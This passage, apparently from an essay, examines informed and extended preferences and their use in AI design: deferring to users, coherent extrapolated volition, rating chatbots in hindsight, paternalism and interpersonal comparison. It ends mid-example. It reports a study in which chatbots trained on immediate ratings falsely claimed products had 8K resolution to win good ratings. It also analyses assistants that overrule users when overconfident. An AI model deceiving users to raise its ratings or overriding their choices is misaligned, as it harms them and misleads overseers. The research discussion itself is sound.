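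The other way is to look at what knowledgeable people prefer. If most people who know about a benefit, from their own experience or other people's, value it highly, someone who shows no interest in it would probably value it about as much if he were better informed. This helps when a person's own preferences contain no clue, as with a man who has never had a close friend. Harsanyi makes an exception for people with a "special disability" that keeps them from enjoying the benefit, such as psychological difficulties in making or keeping friends, or a lack of the education needed to enjoy great literature.

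The exception is hard to apply. A woman who has read a hundred novels and finds them dull may have some such difficulty, or she may just have different tastes. Harsanyi himself expects people's tastes to differ even when they are fully informed. A system that treated every unusual taste as ignorance or disability would assign everyone the majority's preferences.

People who have experienced something are often the people it suits. Suppose half of all city dwellers would be happy on a remote island and half would be miserable. If 20 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second move there, about 91 percent of those who move will be happy. Only about 45 percent of those who stay in the city would be happy on the island, so a system that advised them to move because the islanders are happy would give most of them bad advice.

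### Whose information counts

Harsanyi concedes that anyone who works out Ron's informed preference has to rely on their own information. Likewise, he says, anyone who predicts how another person's life will go must use their own probabilities, not that person's. So Ron has one informed preference relative to what his doctor believes and another relative to what a chatbot believes, rather than a single one that is the same for every observer.

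Suppose instead that Ron correctly asks for A, but the chatbot has learned from an unreliable source that B is the better drug. The chatbot will conclude that Ron's informed preference is for B and that his request is a mistake. His protests won't help, because the chatbot will attribute them to his not knowing the facts. A system that did what Ron asked would have given him the right drug.

Whether a system should defer to Ron therefore depends on how well it knows the limits of its own knowledge. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, build on a result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. An assistant has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and considers the person irrational. Their result concerns uncertainty about what people want, but similar arithmetic applies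 to uncertainty about drugs. Say that the right drug is worth 10 to Ron, the wrong one −10, and no drug 0. The assistant believes with probability *p* that the drug it has in mind is right. It also believes that Ron, if it lets him accept or refuse the drug, will decide correctly 80 percent of the time. The expected values are

acting at once: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

letting Ron decide: 0.8 × 10*p* − 0.2 × 10(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 2.

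Acting at once has a higher expected value when *p* is above 0.8, so the assistant will overrule Ron whenever it trusts itself more than it trusts him. If it is 95 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time, overruling him is worth 2 points on average, while letting him decide is worth 4. The assistant's own calculation would not show this loss. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people reason imperfectly, an assistant will remain under their supervision only if it explicitly accounts for its own uncertainty.

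A simple precaution is to tell Ron the facts and see what he does. If he then asks for A, his actual preference is now informed, and nobody has to guess what he would want if he knew the facts. If he still wants B, he may be stubborn, or he may know about the rash. A system can misuse this precaution by choosing which facts to mention, and Ron can't absorb all the relevant medical information. But telling him the facts gives him a chance to correct the system's information as well as his own.

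### Addiction, caviar and blades of grass

Telling Jack the facts won't stop him smoking, because he already knows them. Harsanyi thinks the only way to find out what is really in an addict's interest is to find out the addict's own well-considered judgement. Jack judges that he should quit, so quitting is his informed preference, however often he gives in. If another smoker thought about the same facts just as carefully and decided to carry on, Harsanyi would accept that judgement too.

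He takes the same view of dying patients who might become addicted to painkillers. Most of them would presumably choose to keep taking the drugs, since they are in terrible pain and addiction matters much less to them. Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. A system that relied only on what knowledgeable patients usually want would have misjudged what Freud wanted.

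The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a different test, in which a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this procedure, a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the consequences of satisfying the desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. Harsanyi finds it unacceptable that Jack's craving would count as rational if it survived this treatment. He asks why an addict who has already judged that he would be better off without the drug should let a procedure he doesn't control settle the matter. If imagining the consequences doesn't remove the craving, the addict can try medication, hypnosis or behaviour therapy.

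In Brandt's account, information changes what a person craves, while in Harsanyi's it changes what the person concludes. A developer could follow Brandt by showing Jack pictures of diseased lungs and checking whether he still clicked on cigarettes, or follow Harsanyi by asking Jack what he had decided. Brandt's test is fairly definite, but Harsanyi's requires someone to judge whether Jack has thought carefully, and Jack may reach different conclusions on Sunday morning and Friday night after thinking equally carefully each time.

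Harsanyi also wants to exclude spurious preferences such as the compulsive hand-washer's. He admits that it can be hard to distinguish a disturbance from a genuine but unusual preference, and suggests that the more pointless and incomprehensible the behaviour, the more likely it is to be a disturbance. His examples include the philosopher John Rawls's imagined man who spends all his time counting blades of grass. Rawls had been willing to accept that counting grass might really be this man's good. Harsanyi's rule counts an eccentric's preferences only if the observer can see the point of them. This rule would be risky for a machine to follow, because it may not understand many human hobbies.

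Griffin's caviar case raises a different problem. Harsanyi dealt with it by including the state of the man's palate in the description of the alternatives. That is enough to decide whether to serve him caviar tonight, but not whether he should spend a month learning to like it. For that, he would have to compare life with his present tastes to life with tastes he has never had.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

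Some philosophers think this comparison defeats the idea of full information when the things compared are ways of life and not just fish eggs. David Sobel set out the problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To choose between being a monk and running a nightclub, a fully informed person has to know what each life is like, and a description may not be enough. If she lives one life after the other, her memories of running a nightclub will keep her from experiencing the monastery as a lifelong monk does. She could instead forget the first life before starting the second and remember both at the end, but Sobel doubts that someone who did this with a great many lives would be in a good position to judge any of them.

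Connie Rosati asked in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) why we should care what a fully informed version of ourselves thinks. Suppose Ana is shy. She can't fully appreciate what it is like to love crowds while she remains shy, so a version of her who appreciated every possible life would need a very different character. That version might recommend a career in politics. Ana could reasonably answer that the preferences of someone so different have no authority over her.

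Philosopher Peter Railton developed one reply, which is to ask what the informed Ana would want the actual Ana to want. A person who knows a city perfectly doesn't need a map, but she would want her ignorant self to carry one. This allows for differences in their needs, but it doesn't explain how one mind could weigh every life, or why Ana should trust that mind's judgment.

A more modest reply requires less information. Ron can choose an antibiotic without having lived as a monk. Harsanyi says that his theory works only if "informed" means having the *relevant* information, which is easy to identify in Ron's case. But relevance can't just mean that the information would change the person's mind. A film shot in a slaughterhouse might make Ron not want his dinner, and it isn't obvious whether the film would have informed him or merely upset him. The objections therefore seem to be a small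 problem for informed preferences about medicines and televisions, but a much larger one for the idea that Peter, who had to choose between mathematics and history, has an exact informed preference for a system to discover.

### Whether a consistent self lies underneath

Economists have a similar dispute about choices that depend on apparently trivial circumstances. Many behavioural economists try to "purify" such choices by removing the effects of error. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that this approach assumes each of us contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They argue that psychology provides no evidence for this agent.

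They discuss a customer who takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even with perfect reasoning and all the information he wants, he may still want whichever looks more tempting when he reaches it, because finding something tempting is not a mistake in reasoning. If so, he has no purified preference between cake and fruit for an economist or an AI system to recover. Patients who accept a treatment when told how many survive and refuse it when told how many die might be in the same position.

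This is a strong objection to assuming that every choice has a correct answer hidden inside the person. It doesn't help Ron's case for B, because he made a factual error that he would recognise, and correcting it requires no theory about an inner agent. A system could correct such errors and treat the rest of the person's informed preferences as incomplete. In the cafeteria, it could offer both the cake and the fruit. Sugden favours giving people the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want over trying to work out what they would want if they were rational.

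### Whether the argument leads to happiness

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, by contrast, thought Harsanyi hadn't gone far enough. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999), he accepts Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences, but argues that they also justify moving from informed preferences to happiness, which Harsanyi had rejected.

When people care about others, adding up satisfied preferences can count the same happiness more than once, which Ng calls multiple counting. Suppose a mother's preferences give her daughter's happiness half as much weight as her own, purely for the daughter's sake. A treat that makes the daughter 4 points happier satisfies the daughter's preferences by 4 and the mother's by 2, for a total of 6. The same treat would make an orphan 5 points happier, but nobody else cares about the orphan, so the total is only 5. The daughter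 therefore gets the treat, because her happiness counts one and a half times. Ng wants to leave out the mother's 2 points, though he would count any happiness the mother herself gained from seeing her daughter happy.

Harsanyi might agree about the orphan, since he says in a note that "external" preferences should not enter the total for society. The mother's preference about what her daughter gets would presumably be external. Excluding such preferences would remove the multiple counting without replacing preferences with happiness.

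Ng also argues that if we discount preferences that result from ignorance or compulsion, we should discount those that result from inborn or acquired irrationality. His examples are caring too little about our future welfare and pursuing biological fitness at the expense of welfare. Ron would accept that he was wrong about the drug, but a well-informed man who cares little about his old age may not accept that he is wrong about anything. To say that he cares "too little", we need a standard, such as happiness over his whole life. Freud is an even harder case for Ng. His refusal of painkillers doesn't seem to have rested on ignorance, concern for other people or neglect of the future, and it probably made him less happy. Ng would have to call the refusal irrational or accept that something besides happiness mattered to Freud.

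The choice between happiness and preferences may matter less to a designer than to a philosopher. Ng grants that happiness is difficult to use directly and that in practice it may usually be best to aim at satisfying preferences.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a much more ambitious correction for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with a case like Ron's, in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred should give him box B.

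Yudkowsky's AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Harsanyi corrects only people's information and how they use it, and leaves their values unchanged. Yudkowsky's extra conditions could change those values, although he tries to let people's own wishes guide the change. These conditions help with some cases that facts can't settle. For example, Jack wishes he were a person who didn't smoke, so if he were more like that person, he would want not to smoke.

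Yudkowsky recognised that extrapolation might go badly, and he named three kinds of difficulty. "Spread" is uncertainty about what the person would want. "Muddle" is conflict among the extrapolated wishes. "Distance" is how hard it would be to get the present person to accept the result. Fred's case has almost no distance, because he would agree as soon as he looked in the box. The distance would be much greater if a system concluded that Fred would really want to give up diamonds, friends and his body. The system might then have to override everything he now says, and he could not check its work.

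Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson pointed out in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013) that the single-person version of this proposal closely resembles the philosophers' full-information accounts, so Sobel's objections apply to it. One objection is that a vastly better informed Ana might see the actual Ana as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggested that an AI might avoid some of these problems by extrapolating a person in many different ways and letting the resulting versions negotiate, like members of a parliament. No single mind would then have to remember every life. But the designers would have to decide which versions to include and how they vote, and different rules could lead to different instructions for Ana.

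### Why more observation does not supply the correction

Nobody knows how to carry out such an extrapolation, so developers may instead collect more data on what people do. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue against aligning systems to observed behaviour before deployment. Many errors in such data don't shrink as the sample grows. People who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree, some participants will tend to choose whichever answer comes first, and unrecorded factors may explain the choices.

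The same is true of a shared mistake. Suppose 70 percent of pneumonia patients ask for B because of a rumour. A random sample of a hundred patients will usually give a figure between about 61 and 79 percent, and a sample of a million will give one very close to 70. Neither sample shows what the patients would want if they hadn't heard the rumour. Rodemann and colleagues add that people react to the systems that learn from them. A chatbot's answers, for example, may change what its users later consider a good answer.

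One recommendation is to start from explicit principles. For example, people generally agree that if they prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, they should prefer *x* to *z*, but they often break this rule when they have many options. A system that imitated their choices would copy these inconsistencies. In a procedure that Rodemann and colleagues describe, the system infers what follows from each answer and doesn't ask the person to confirm it. This guarantees that the recorded preferences are consistent, but they may still be wrong. If Ana prefers *x* to *y* but says by mistake that she prefers *y* to *z*, the procedure may wrongly conclude that she prefers *x* to *z* and never give her the chance to correct it.

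In an experiment, Rodemann and colleagues compared two ways of choosing words from the same language model. The first scored higher on a measure of how closely the text resembled human writing (87 against 83), while the second scored higher on a measure that combined coherence with variety (90 against 82). Human judges found the second method's text more coherent in 66 percent of cases and more fluent in 59 percent. This is good evidence that imitating what people write differs from giving them what they like to read. However, it doesn't show that principles can replace observation, since the judges' observed preferences were needed to show which measure was better. Rodemann and colleagues also acknowledge that learning from behaviour can be cheap and effective for well-defined tasks such as summarising text.

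### Rating advice after the outcome

A more practical way to approximate informed preferences is to wait until people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ratings given straight after a conversation reward a chatbot for raising the user's hopes. Suppose Ana needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable one at the lowest price is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot convinces her that a television is 90 percent likely to be suitable, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it and gives the chatbot a good rating. If she buys it and it lacks 8K, she gets −1. An honest chatbot that told her to keep looking would have left her with 0, but it might have got a lower rating.

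Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation has a language model simulate the user's decision and its outcome, and collects the rating only after revealing that outcome. The chatbot being trained can still influence what the user decides to buy, but it can't improve its rating by making the user believe in a feature that the simulated product lacks. In one example, a model trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the model trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

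Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots on ratings from language models, then tested the chatbots with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
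|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. Users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would, on average, have done better to buy nothing, and their initial ratings had no significant correlation with how much they actually benefited.

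This is impressive evidence that factual errors can be corrected, but the shop was an easy setting. The researchers told participants what to want, the products had known features, and the outcome arrived within minutes. Peter's choice of career is harder, because nobody could simulate thirty years of history teaching with much confidence. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the simulation give the chatbot no incentive to mislead people, but these errors could still teach it something false. If the simulating model treated the rumour about drug B as true, the simulated Ron would recover and leave an excellent rating.

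Real outcomes avoid this problem but are harder to collect. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then to rate it again when they opened a related email. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of these conversations, falling in 32. One participant had confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to her colleagues, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Another raised his rating after reading research papers on the subject.

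The fall in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), but the changes in the other four qualities tested, including accuracy and relevance, were not. If the five tests were independent, at least one would give a *p*-value this low by chance about a fifth of the time. An email on the same topic also doesn't prove that someone acted on the advice, and one participant said that the repeated questions had made her more critical. Still, the outdated workplace policy is an example of a problem that an immediate rating can miss.

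### Thinking before rating

Waiting for the outcome won't help if the rater had no real preference to begin with. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that many ratings are answers people made up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent raters from their data changed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that raters failed to notice when researchers swapped their choice for the one they had rejected. Many ordinary ratings may therefore belong in Harsanyi's category of spurious preferences.

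Stronger preferences seem more genuine. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer 73.9 percent of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6 percent if they had called it slightly better. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models. This is a sensible filter, though a person can be consistently and strongly wrong, as Ron was.

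*Aligning to Illusions* recommends, among other things, having people state their criteria before they choose. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tried something similar with 30 participants. In the larger of its two studies, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent was picking apples respectfully among other agents' orchards. Each person criticised several examples. A language model then suggested which features the person seemed to care about and which others they might consider, and the person replied. The model next asked about the example it was least sure of, then used the whole conversation to predict the person's judgements of 50 new scenes. Its predictions were 9 to 12 percent more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective dialogue.

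Blair and colleagues explained the rules of the game in advance, so that differences would reflect people's opinions and not their assumptions about how it worked. Participants still disagreed widely about what was respectful. This fits Harsanyi's expectation that people with the same information will have different preferences, although the game, set in an orchard on a six-by-six grid, poses no serious moral dilemma. The result also doesn't establish that reflection improved anyone's judgement. Participants judged the 50 scenes after the dialogue, so the system may have predicted their views better partly because the dialogue had helped to form them.

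### When a system may act against someone's wishes

Even if a system correctly identified Ron's informed preference, that would not justify imposing it on him. Harsanyi separates the theory of what is good for people from the question of when others may interfere. He thinks that in a democratic society we may use coercion to stop someone from harming himself, which he calls positive paternalism, only if the person would otherwise suffer utterly intolerable damage or seriously harm innocent bystanders. In his view, we are generally free to practise negative paternalism, or refusing to help. For example, we may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but we have no right to use force to stop him from drinking.

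By this standard, an assistant could decline to order Jack's cigarettes but could not block his bank card when he went to buy them himself. A doctor could refuse to prescribe B for Ron and recommend A, but could not inject him with A while he objected. Secretly putting A in a bottle labelled B seems to belong with coercion, because it takes the decision away from Ron as completely as force would.

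The distinction between a refusal and a ban works because an alcoholic who is refused a drink can usually find another bar. If one AI system handled all of Ron's prescriptions, or all of Jack's shopping, its refusal would have much the same effect as a ban. Relying on one system would also remove a protection against its errors. When Ron is right about the drug and the system is wrong, he can go to another pharmacy, provided that it doesn't use the same system.

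## Comparing people by means of extended preferences

Ahmed and Ben know all the facts and still both want the one free seat in their friend's car. Whoever doesn't get it has to take the bus. To decide between them, a system needs an interpersonal comparison, which it can't get just by looking at Ahmed's preferences and Ben's preferences side by side.

### Why two separate rankings give no comparison

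Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, distinguish two kinds of comparison. A comparison of levels is about who is better off. For example, Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. A comparison of units is about how much people gain or lose. For example, the gap between Victoria and the slave was larger than that between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who doesn't. Most people would accept both statements, and they rely on similar comparisons when they give money away. Someone who pays five dollars towards a mosquito net assumes that the child who sleeps under it gains more than the donor loses.

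Suppose we represent Ahmed's preferences by giving the car 10 and the bus 4, and Ben's by giving the car 8 and the bus 6. Ahmed seems to lose 6 points by taking the bus, and Ben only 2. But Ben's number for the car only has to be higher than his number for the bus, so we could just as well use 80 and 60. He now seems to lose 20 points, although nothing about him has changed.

Asking about gambles adds information about each man separately. Suppose both could also walk, which neither would enjoy. If Ahmed is indifferent between taking the bus and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the car and a 60 percent chance of walking, then by the usual rules of decision theory the bus is, for him, 40 percent of the way up from walking to the car. For Ben it might be 75 percent of the way. We still don't know whether the distance from walking to the car is longer for Ahmed or for Ben, because neither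 man's gambles include being the other.

### How a single ranking supplies one

Clara, who knows both men, can consider gambles that do include this. Suppose she would most like to be Ahmed in the car, followed by Ben in the car, Ben on the bus, and Ahmed on the bus, each time with that man's own attitudes. Her ranking already implies a comparison of levels, since it puts Ahmed below Ben if both take the bus.

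To compare units, give being Ahmed in the car 10 and being Ahmed on the bus 0. If Clara is indifferent between being Ben in the car and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of being Ahmed in the car and a 10 percent chance of being Ahmed on the bus, Ben in the car gets 9. If the corresponding chance for Ben on the bus is 60 percent, it gets 6. Ahmed then loses 10 points by taking the bus and Ben loses 3. Multiplying Clara's numbers by ten makes no difference to the comparison, because it changes both men's losses together. (As Greaves and Lederman note, some theorists, including Amartya Sen, dispute that choices between gambles measure amounts of well-being at all.)

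Harsanyi thought such a comparison could use either the laws of psychology or empathy, and he relied on empathy because he thought too little was known about the laws. A calculation from psychological laws should give the same result whoever does it, but when Clara uses empathy, she forms a preference of her own, which her tastes may have influenced.

Harsanyi knew this, and compared the observer to a historian with strong political views, who can't get rid of them completely but can come reasonably close by trying hard. He also recommended the philosopher Charles Taylor's approach to foreign cultures, which is to give their values a sympathetic hearing and be willing to revise one's own. Even Socrates, he said, can't compare a fool's satisfaction with his own until he sympathetically understands what the fool cares about. Harsanyi expected different observers to reach fairly similar conclusions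 most of the time, but gave no data to support this.

### The argument that everyone has the same extended preferences

In earlier work, most fully in a book of 1977, Harsanyi had made a much stronger claim, that everyone's extended preferences are ultimately the same. Clara's ranking would then be more than her own opinion. Broome reconstructs the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Every preference has causes, such as a person's genes, education and experience.
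2. People with exactly the same causes would have the same preferences, so a function that includes all the causes fits everyone.
3. We can also include these causes in the extended alternatives, so that people compare whole packages of circumstances, attitudes and the history behind the attitudes.
4. Nothing that makes people differ is then left outside the packages, so everyone must rank the packages alike.

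Greaves and Lederman illustrate the argument with two people. One prefers a life of adventure combined with a taste for adventure, and the other prefers a life of quiet contemplation combined with a taste for contemplation. Harsanyi would have said that these descriptions of the lives were incomplete, and that both people would prefer the same life if each description included whatever had produced the taste.

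Broome shows what is wrong with this by returning to the woman who cares about comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*. This time the cause of her priorities is her age, *t*, instead of the comfort she already has. Her utility is

(*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

Suppose she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. With natural logarithms, her utility at age 40 is 0.4 × 4.09 + 0.6 × 3.69 = 3.85. At age 60 it is 0.6 × 4.09 + 0.4 × 3.69 = 3.93. The same life appears to suit her better when she is older.

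As before, dividing the formula by the weight on comfort, here *t*/100, leaves her preferences at any given age unchanged.

| Utility of 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement | Age 40 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Formula divided by *t*/100 | 9.63 | 6.55 |

Both formulas correctly predict everything she would choose at 40 and at 60. But one implies that she is better off at 60, and the other that she is better off at 40. No amount of data on these choices could show at which age she is better off, because they are all choices between amounts of comfort and excitement. She may well have a preference about her age, but neither formula includes it.

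Broome puts the point by saying that a cause of preference is not an object of preference. The function in step 2 may be the same for everyone, but it describes many different rankings, one for each set of causes, and it doesn't combine them into a single ranking that everyone shares. (A telephone directory is also the same for everyone, and it doesn't follow that everyone has the same number.)

Adding the causes to the packages doesn't help either, because thinking about a cause doesn't free anyone from its influence. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's attitudes than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's attitudes, since an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He realises that he wouldn't value knowledge so much if he were a financial adviser, but he values it now, and he expects that a financial adviser would have the opposite preference. Even if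 both of them read the full history of how they came to have their attitudes, they would still judge the two lives by their own values.

The same mistake can make an addiction look like a benefit. Broome finds it in a model by the economist Menahem Yaari, who avoided it in later work. In Broome's simplified version, a woman drank *w*<sub>1</sub> units of whisky yesterday and has *w*<sub>2</sub> units of whisky and *b* of bread today. Her utility today is *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + *b*, so the more she drank yesterday, the more she wants whisky today. If she has 2 units of whisky and 3 of bread today, then drinking 3 units yesterday instead of 1 raises her utility from 5 to 9, and the extra drinking seems to have done her good. But dividing by *w*<sub>1</sub> gives *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b*/*w*<sub>1</sub>, which represents the same preferences about today's whisky and bread, and by this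 formula the extra drinking lowers her utility from 5 to 3. A recommender system would make the same mistake if it counted the growing appeal of its videos as a growing benefit to the viewer.

The same mistake is easy to make with reward models that have personal weights. Job B's total was 6.8 for Ben and job A's was 6.5 for Ana, but this doesn't mean that Ben would be better off in B than Ana in A. Each person's weights added up to one only as a convenient convention, which has no bearing on how much either of them has at stake.

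Broome finds a second argument for shared extended preferences mixed in with the causal one. Suppose Clara imagines taking on all of Ahmed's characteristics. Nothing of her own personality would be left, so being Ahmed on the bus would be exactly as good for her as it is for Ahmed. The same is true for anyone else. So if people prefer whatever would be better for them, they should all agree about whether they would rather be Ahmed or Ben.

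Broome accepts all of this except the assumption that people prefer whatever would be better for them. One might defend the assumption by saying that a life is better for someone because they prefer it. But then Ahmed would be worse off than Ben because of a preference of Clara's, which is hard to believe. One might instead say only that rational and well-informed people tend to prefer what is better for them. Broome doubts that being rational and well informed would make the academic and the financial adviser agree. The academic values knowledge and the adviser values an opulent way of life. Neither seems to be making a mistake, and there may be no fact about which life is better.

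### Whether anyone can prefer to be someone else

Ordinary people seem to have extended preferences, whether or not they all have the same ones. Greaves and Lederman point out that it is good English to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. One might object that John can't be either of them, and that if he knows this, it is unclear what he prefers.

Greaves and Lederman answer by comparing such preferences with beliefs about oneself. The philosopher John Perry describes knowing that somebody in a supermarket is spilling sugar. He straightens the sack in his cart only when he realises that he himself is making the mess. Another philosopher, David Lewis, discusses a madman called Heimson who believes that he is David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume and still be wrong about which person he himself is.

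Philosophers describe such beliefs using centred worlds, each a pair of a possible world and a person in it. The world in which Ahmed gets the car and Ben takes the bus gives one pair with Ahmed at the centre and another with Ben at the centre. Clara's extended preference is a ranking of pairs like these. In an ordinary preference, such as Ahmed's for the car, the same person is at the centre of both alternatives. Clara can have an extended preference without anyone becoming someone else, and without forgetting who she is, because people can prefer things they know to be false, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick.

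This seems a good answer to the objection. It also means that a system can't learn whether Clara would rather be Ahmed or Ben from what she buys, watches or clicks on, since she never gets to make that choice. It would have to learn such preferences from what people say.

### Three ways for the theory to fail

Greaves and Lederman argue that even if extended preferences make sense, they can't explain what makes one person better off than another unless people share them. Their argument uses two characters from Broome. Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more than intellectual achievement.

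Suppose each has a talent for the other's job, so that Neil would make greater discoveries than Olga, and Olga would earn more at a bank than Neil. They might then rank four lives as follows, assuming each keeps their own attitudes in either job.

| | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | being Neil, an academic | being Olga, a banker |
| Second | being Olga, an academic | being Neil, a banker |
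| Third | being Olga, a banker | being Neil, an academic |
| Worst | being Neil, a banker | being Olga, an academic |

If well-being depends on a person's own preferences, Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, and the reverse is true for Neil. Both would rather be Olga the banker than Neil the banker, and Neil the academic than Olga the academic. Suppose everyone else ranks the four lives as either Olga or Neil does, so that these two preferences are unanimous. If we respect unanimous preferences, Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic. This is impossible for the same reason that no utility function can represent circular preferences among ice cream, pie and cake.

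The trouble would disappear if everyone had to rank Olga's possible lives as Olga does, and Neil's as Neil does. Harsanyi called this requirement the principle of acceptance and defended it as a matter of consumers' sovereignty, the idea that people's interests depend on their own preferences and not on someone else's view of what is good for them. Greaves and Lederman reply that Quinn can fully respect Petra's right to order meat in a restaurant without sharing her preference. He may still feel that, if he were Petra, he would rather be eating the fish.

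The theory can then go in three directions, and Greaves and Lederman find a serious fault in each.

If people keep their own values when they become fully informed, as Harsanyi wanted, the principle of acceptance is false. For example, Olga may think so little of what bankers care about that she would rather be an academic than a banker even if she had a banker's preferences. If comparisons respect extended preferences like hers, they could imply that Neil would be better off at a university, although he knows all the facts and wants to work at a bank. This would mean giving up the idea that Neil's well-being depends on his own preferences.

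Suppose instead that a rational and informed person never prefers a worse life to a better one. Olga must now accept that the bank is better for Neil. But if two such people disagree about which of two lives is preferable, neither life can be better, because one person would then prefer the worse life. Greaves and Lederman imagine someone who thinks education is bad for people. If this person is rational and informed, a better education can't make one person better off than another, even if their lives are otherwise alike. In a large country, people will disagree about nearly every comparison, so hardly anyone will be better off than anyone else.

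Suppose instead that rational people's extended preferences always exactly match the facts about who is better off. Then rational people all agree, so at least one of Olga and Neil must be irrational. But the theory can't explain which one, since it defines the better life as the one that rational people prefer and rational people as those who prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then counting people as rational only if they have correct beliefs about arithmetic. The theory also implies that what Robert would want if he were fully informed could change just because Sarah exists, since his preferences would have to agree with hers.

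All three faults matter most to a philosopher who wants to explain what well-being is. A designer might accept each person's word about their own life and consult other people's extended preferences only when comparing one person with another. But this combination produces the circle involving Olga and Neil, so the designer would sometimes have to overrule a comparison that everybody agrees on.

### Sympathy and many observers

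Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, tries to repair Harsanyi's approach, which he argues ignores the limits of personal identity. Suppose Clara is comparing her friends with a man who has been deaf from birth. A person with that history might no longer be Clara, so she may be unable to put herself fully in his place. Adler proposes that observers use sympathy, meaning care and concern, instead of empathy. Clara would then ask what she wants for this man because she cares about him, without having to imagine being him. Adler also expects sympathetic observers to differ, and he bases comparisons on many observers' rankings instead of a single ranking that everyone is supposed to share.

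Greaves and Lederman object that, on Adler's account, an extended preference between two people's lives is a belief about which of them is better off. If so, the preference can't be what makes that person better off. This is a problem for a theory of well-being, but less of a problem for a designer, who may want such a belief from a careful and well-disposed observer.

Replacing empathy with sympathy doesn't make observers agree, so someone still has to combine their views. In a 2012 book, Adler suggested that one life is at least as good as another only if every observer ranks it at least as high. Greaves and Lederman think this would make most lives impossible to compare. Suppose each of 10,000 observers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dissenting from the usual view about two lives. The chance that none dissents is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

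A bolder rule is hard to find. Greaves and Lederman adapt a famous theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to show that, under certain conditions, a rule must give every observer a veto over any claim that one life is better than another. The conditions are that the rule

- follows the observers when they all strictly prefer one life to another
- treats observers even-handedly, although each person's view of their own life may count for more
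- works for a wide variety of rankings
- puts *x* above *z* whenever it puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*
- compares two lives only by how observers rank those two.

They call this the Spinelessness Theorem. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it doesn't require the rule to compare every pair of lives. Under the last condition, it also makes no difference whether observers supply utilities or rankings.

Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the last condition. The Kemeny-Young rule, for example, does not satisfy it. This rule chooses the overall ranking that disagrees least with the observers' rankings, counting one disagreement each time an observer ranks a pair the other way. Suppose seven observers consider who is best off among Ana, Ben and Ahmed.

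| Number of observers | Best off | Middle | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ana | Ben | Ahmed |
| 2 | Ben | Ahmed | Ana |
| 2 | Ahmed | Ana | Ben |

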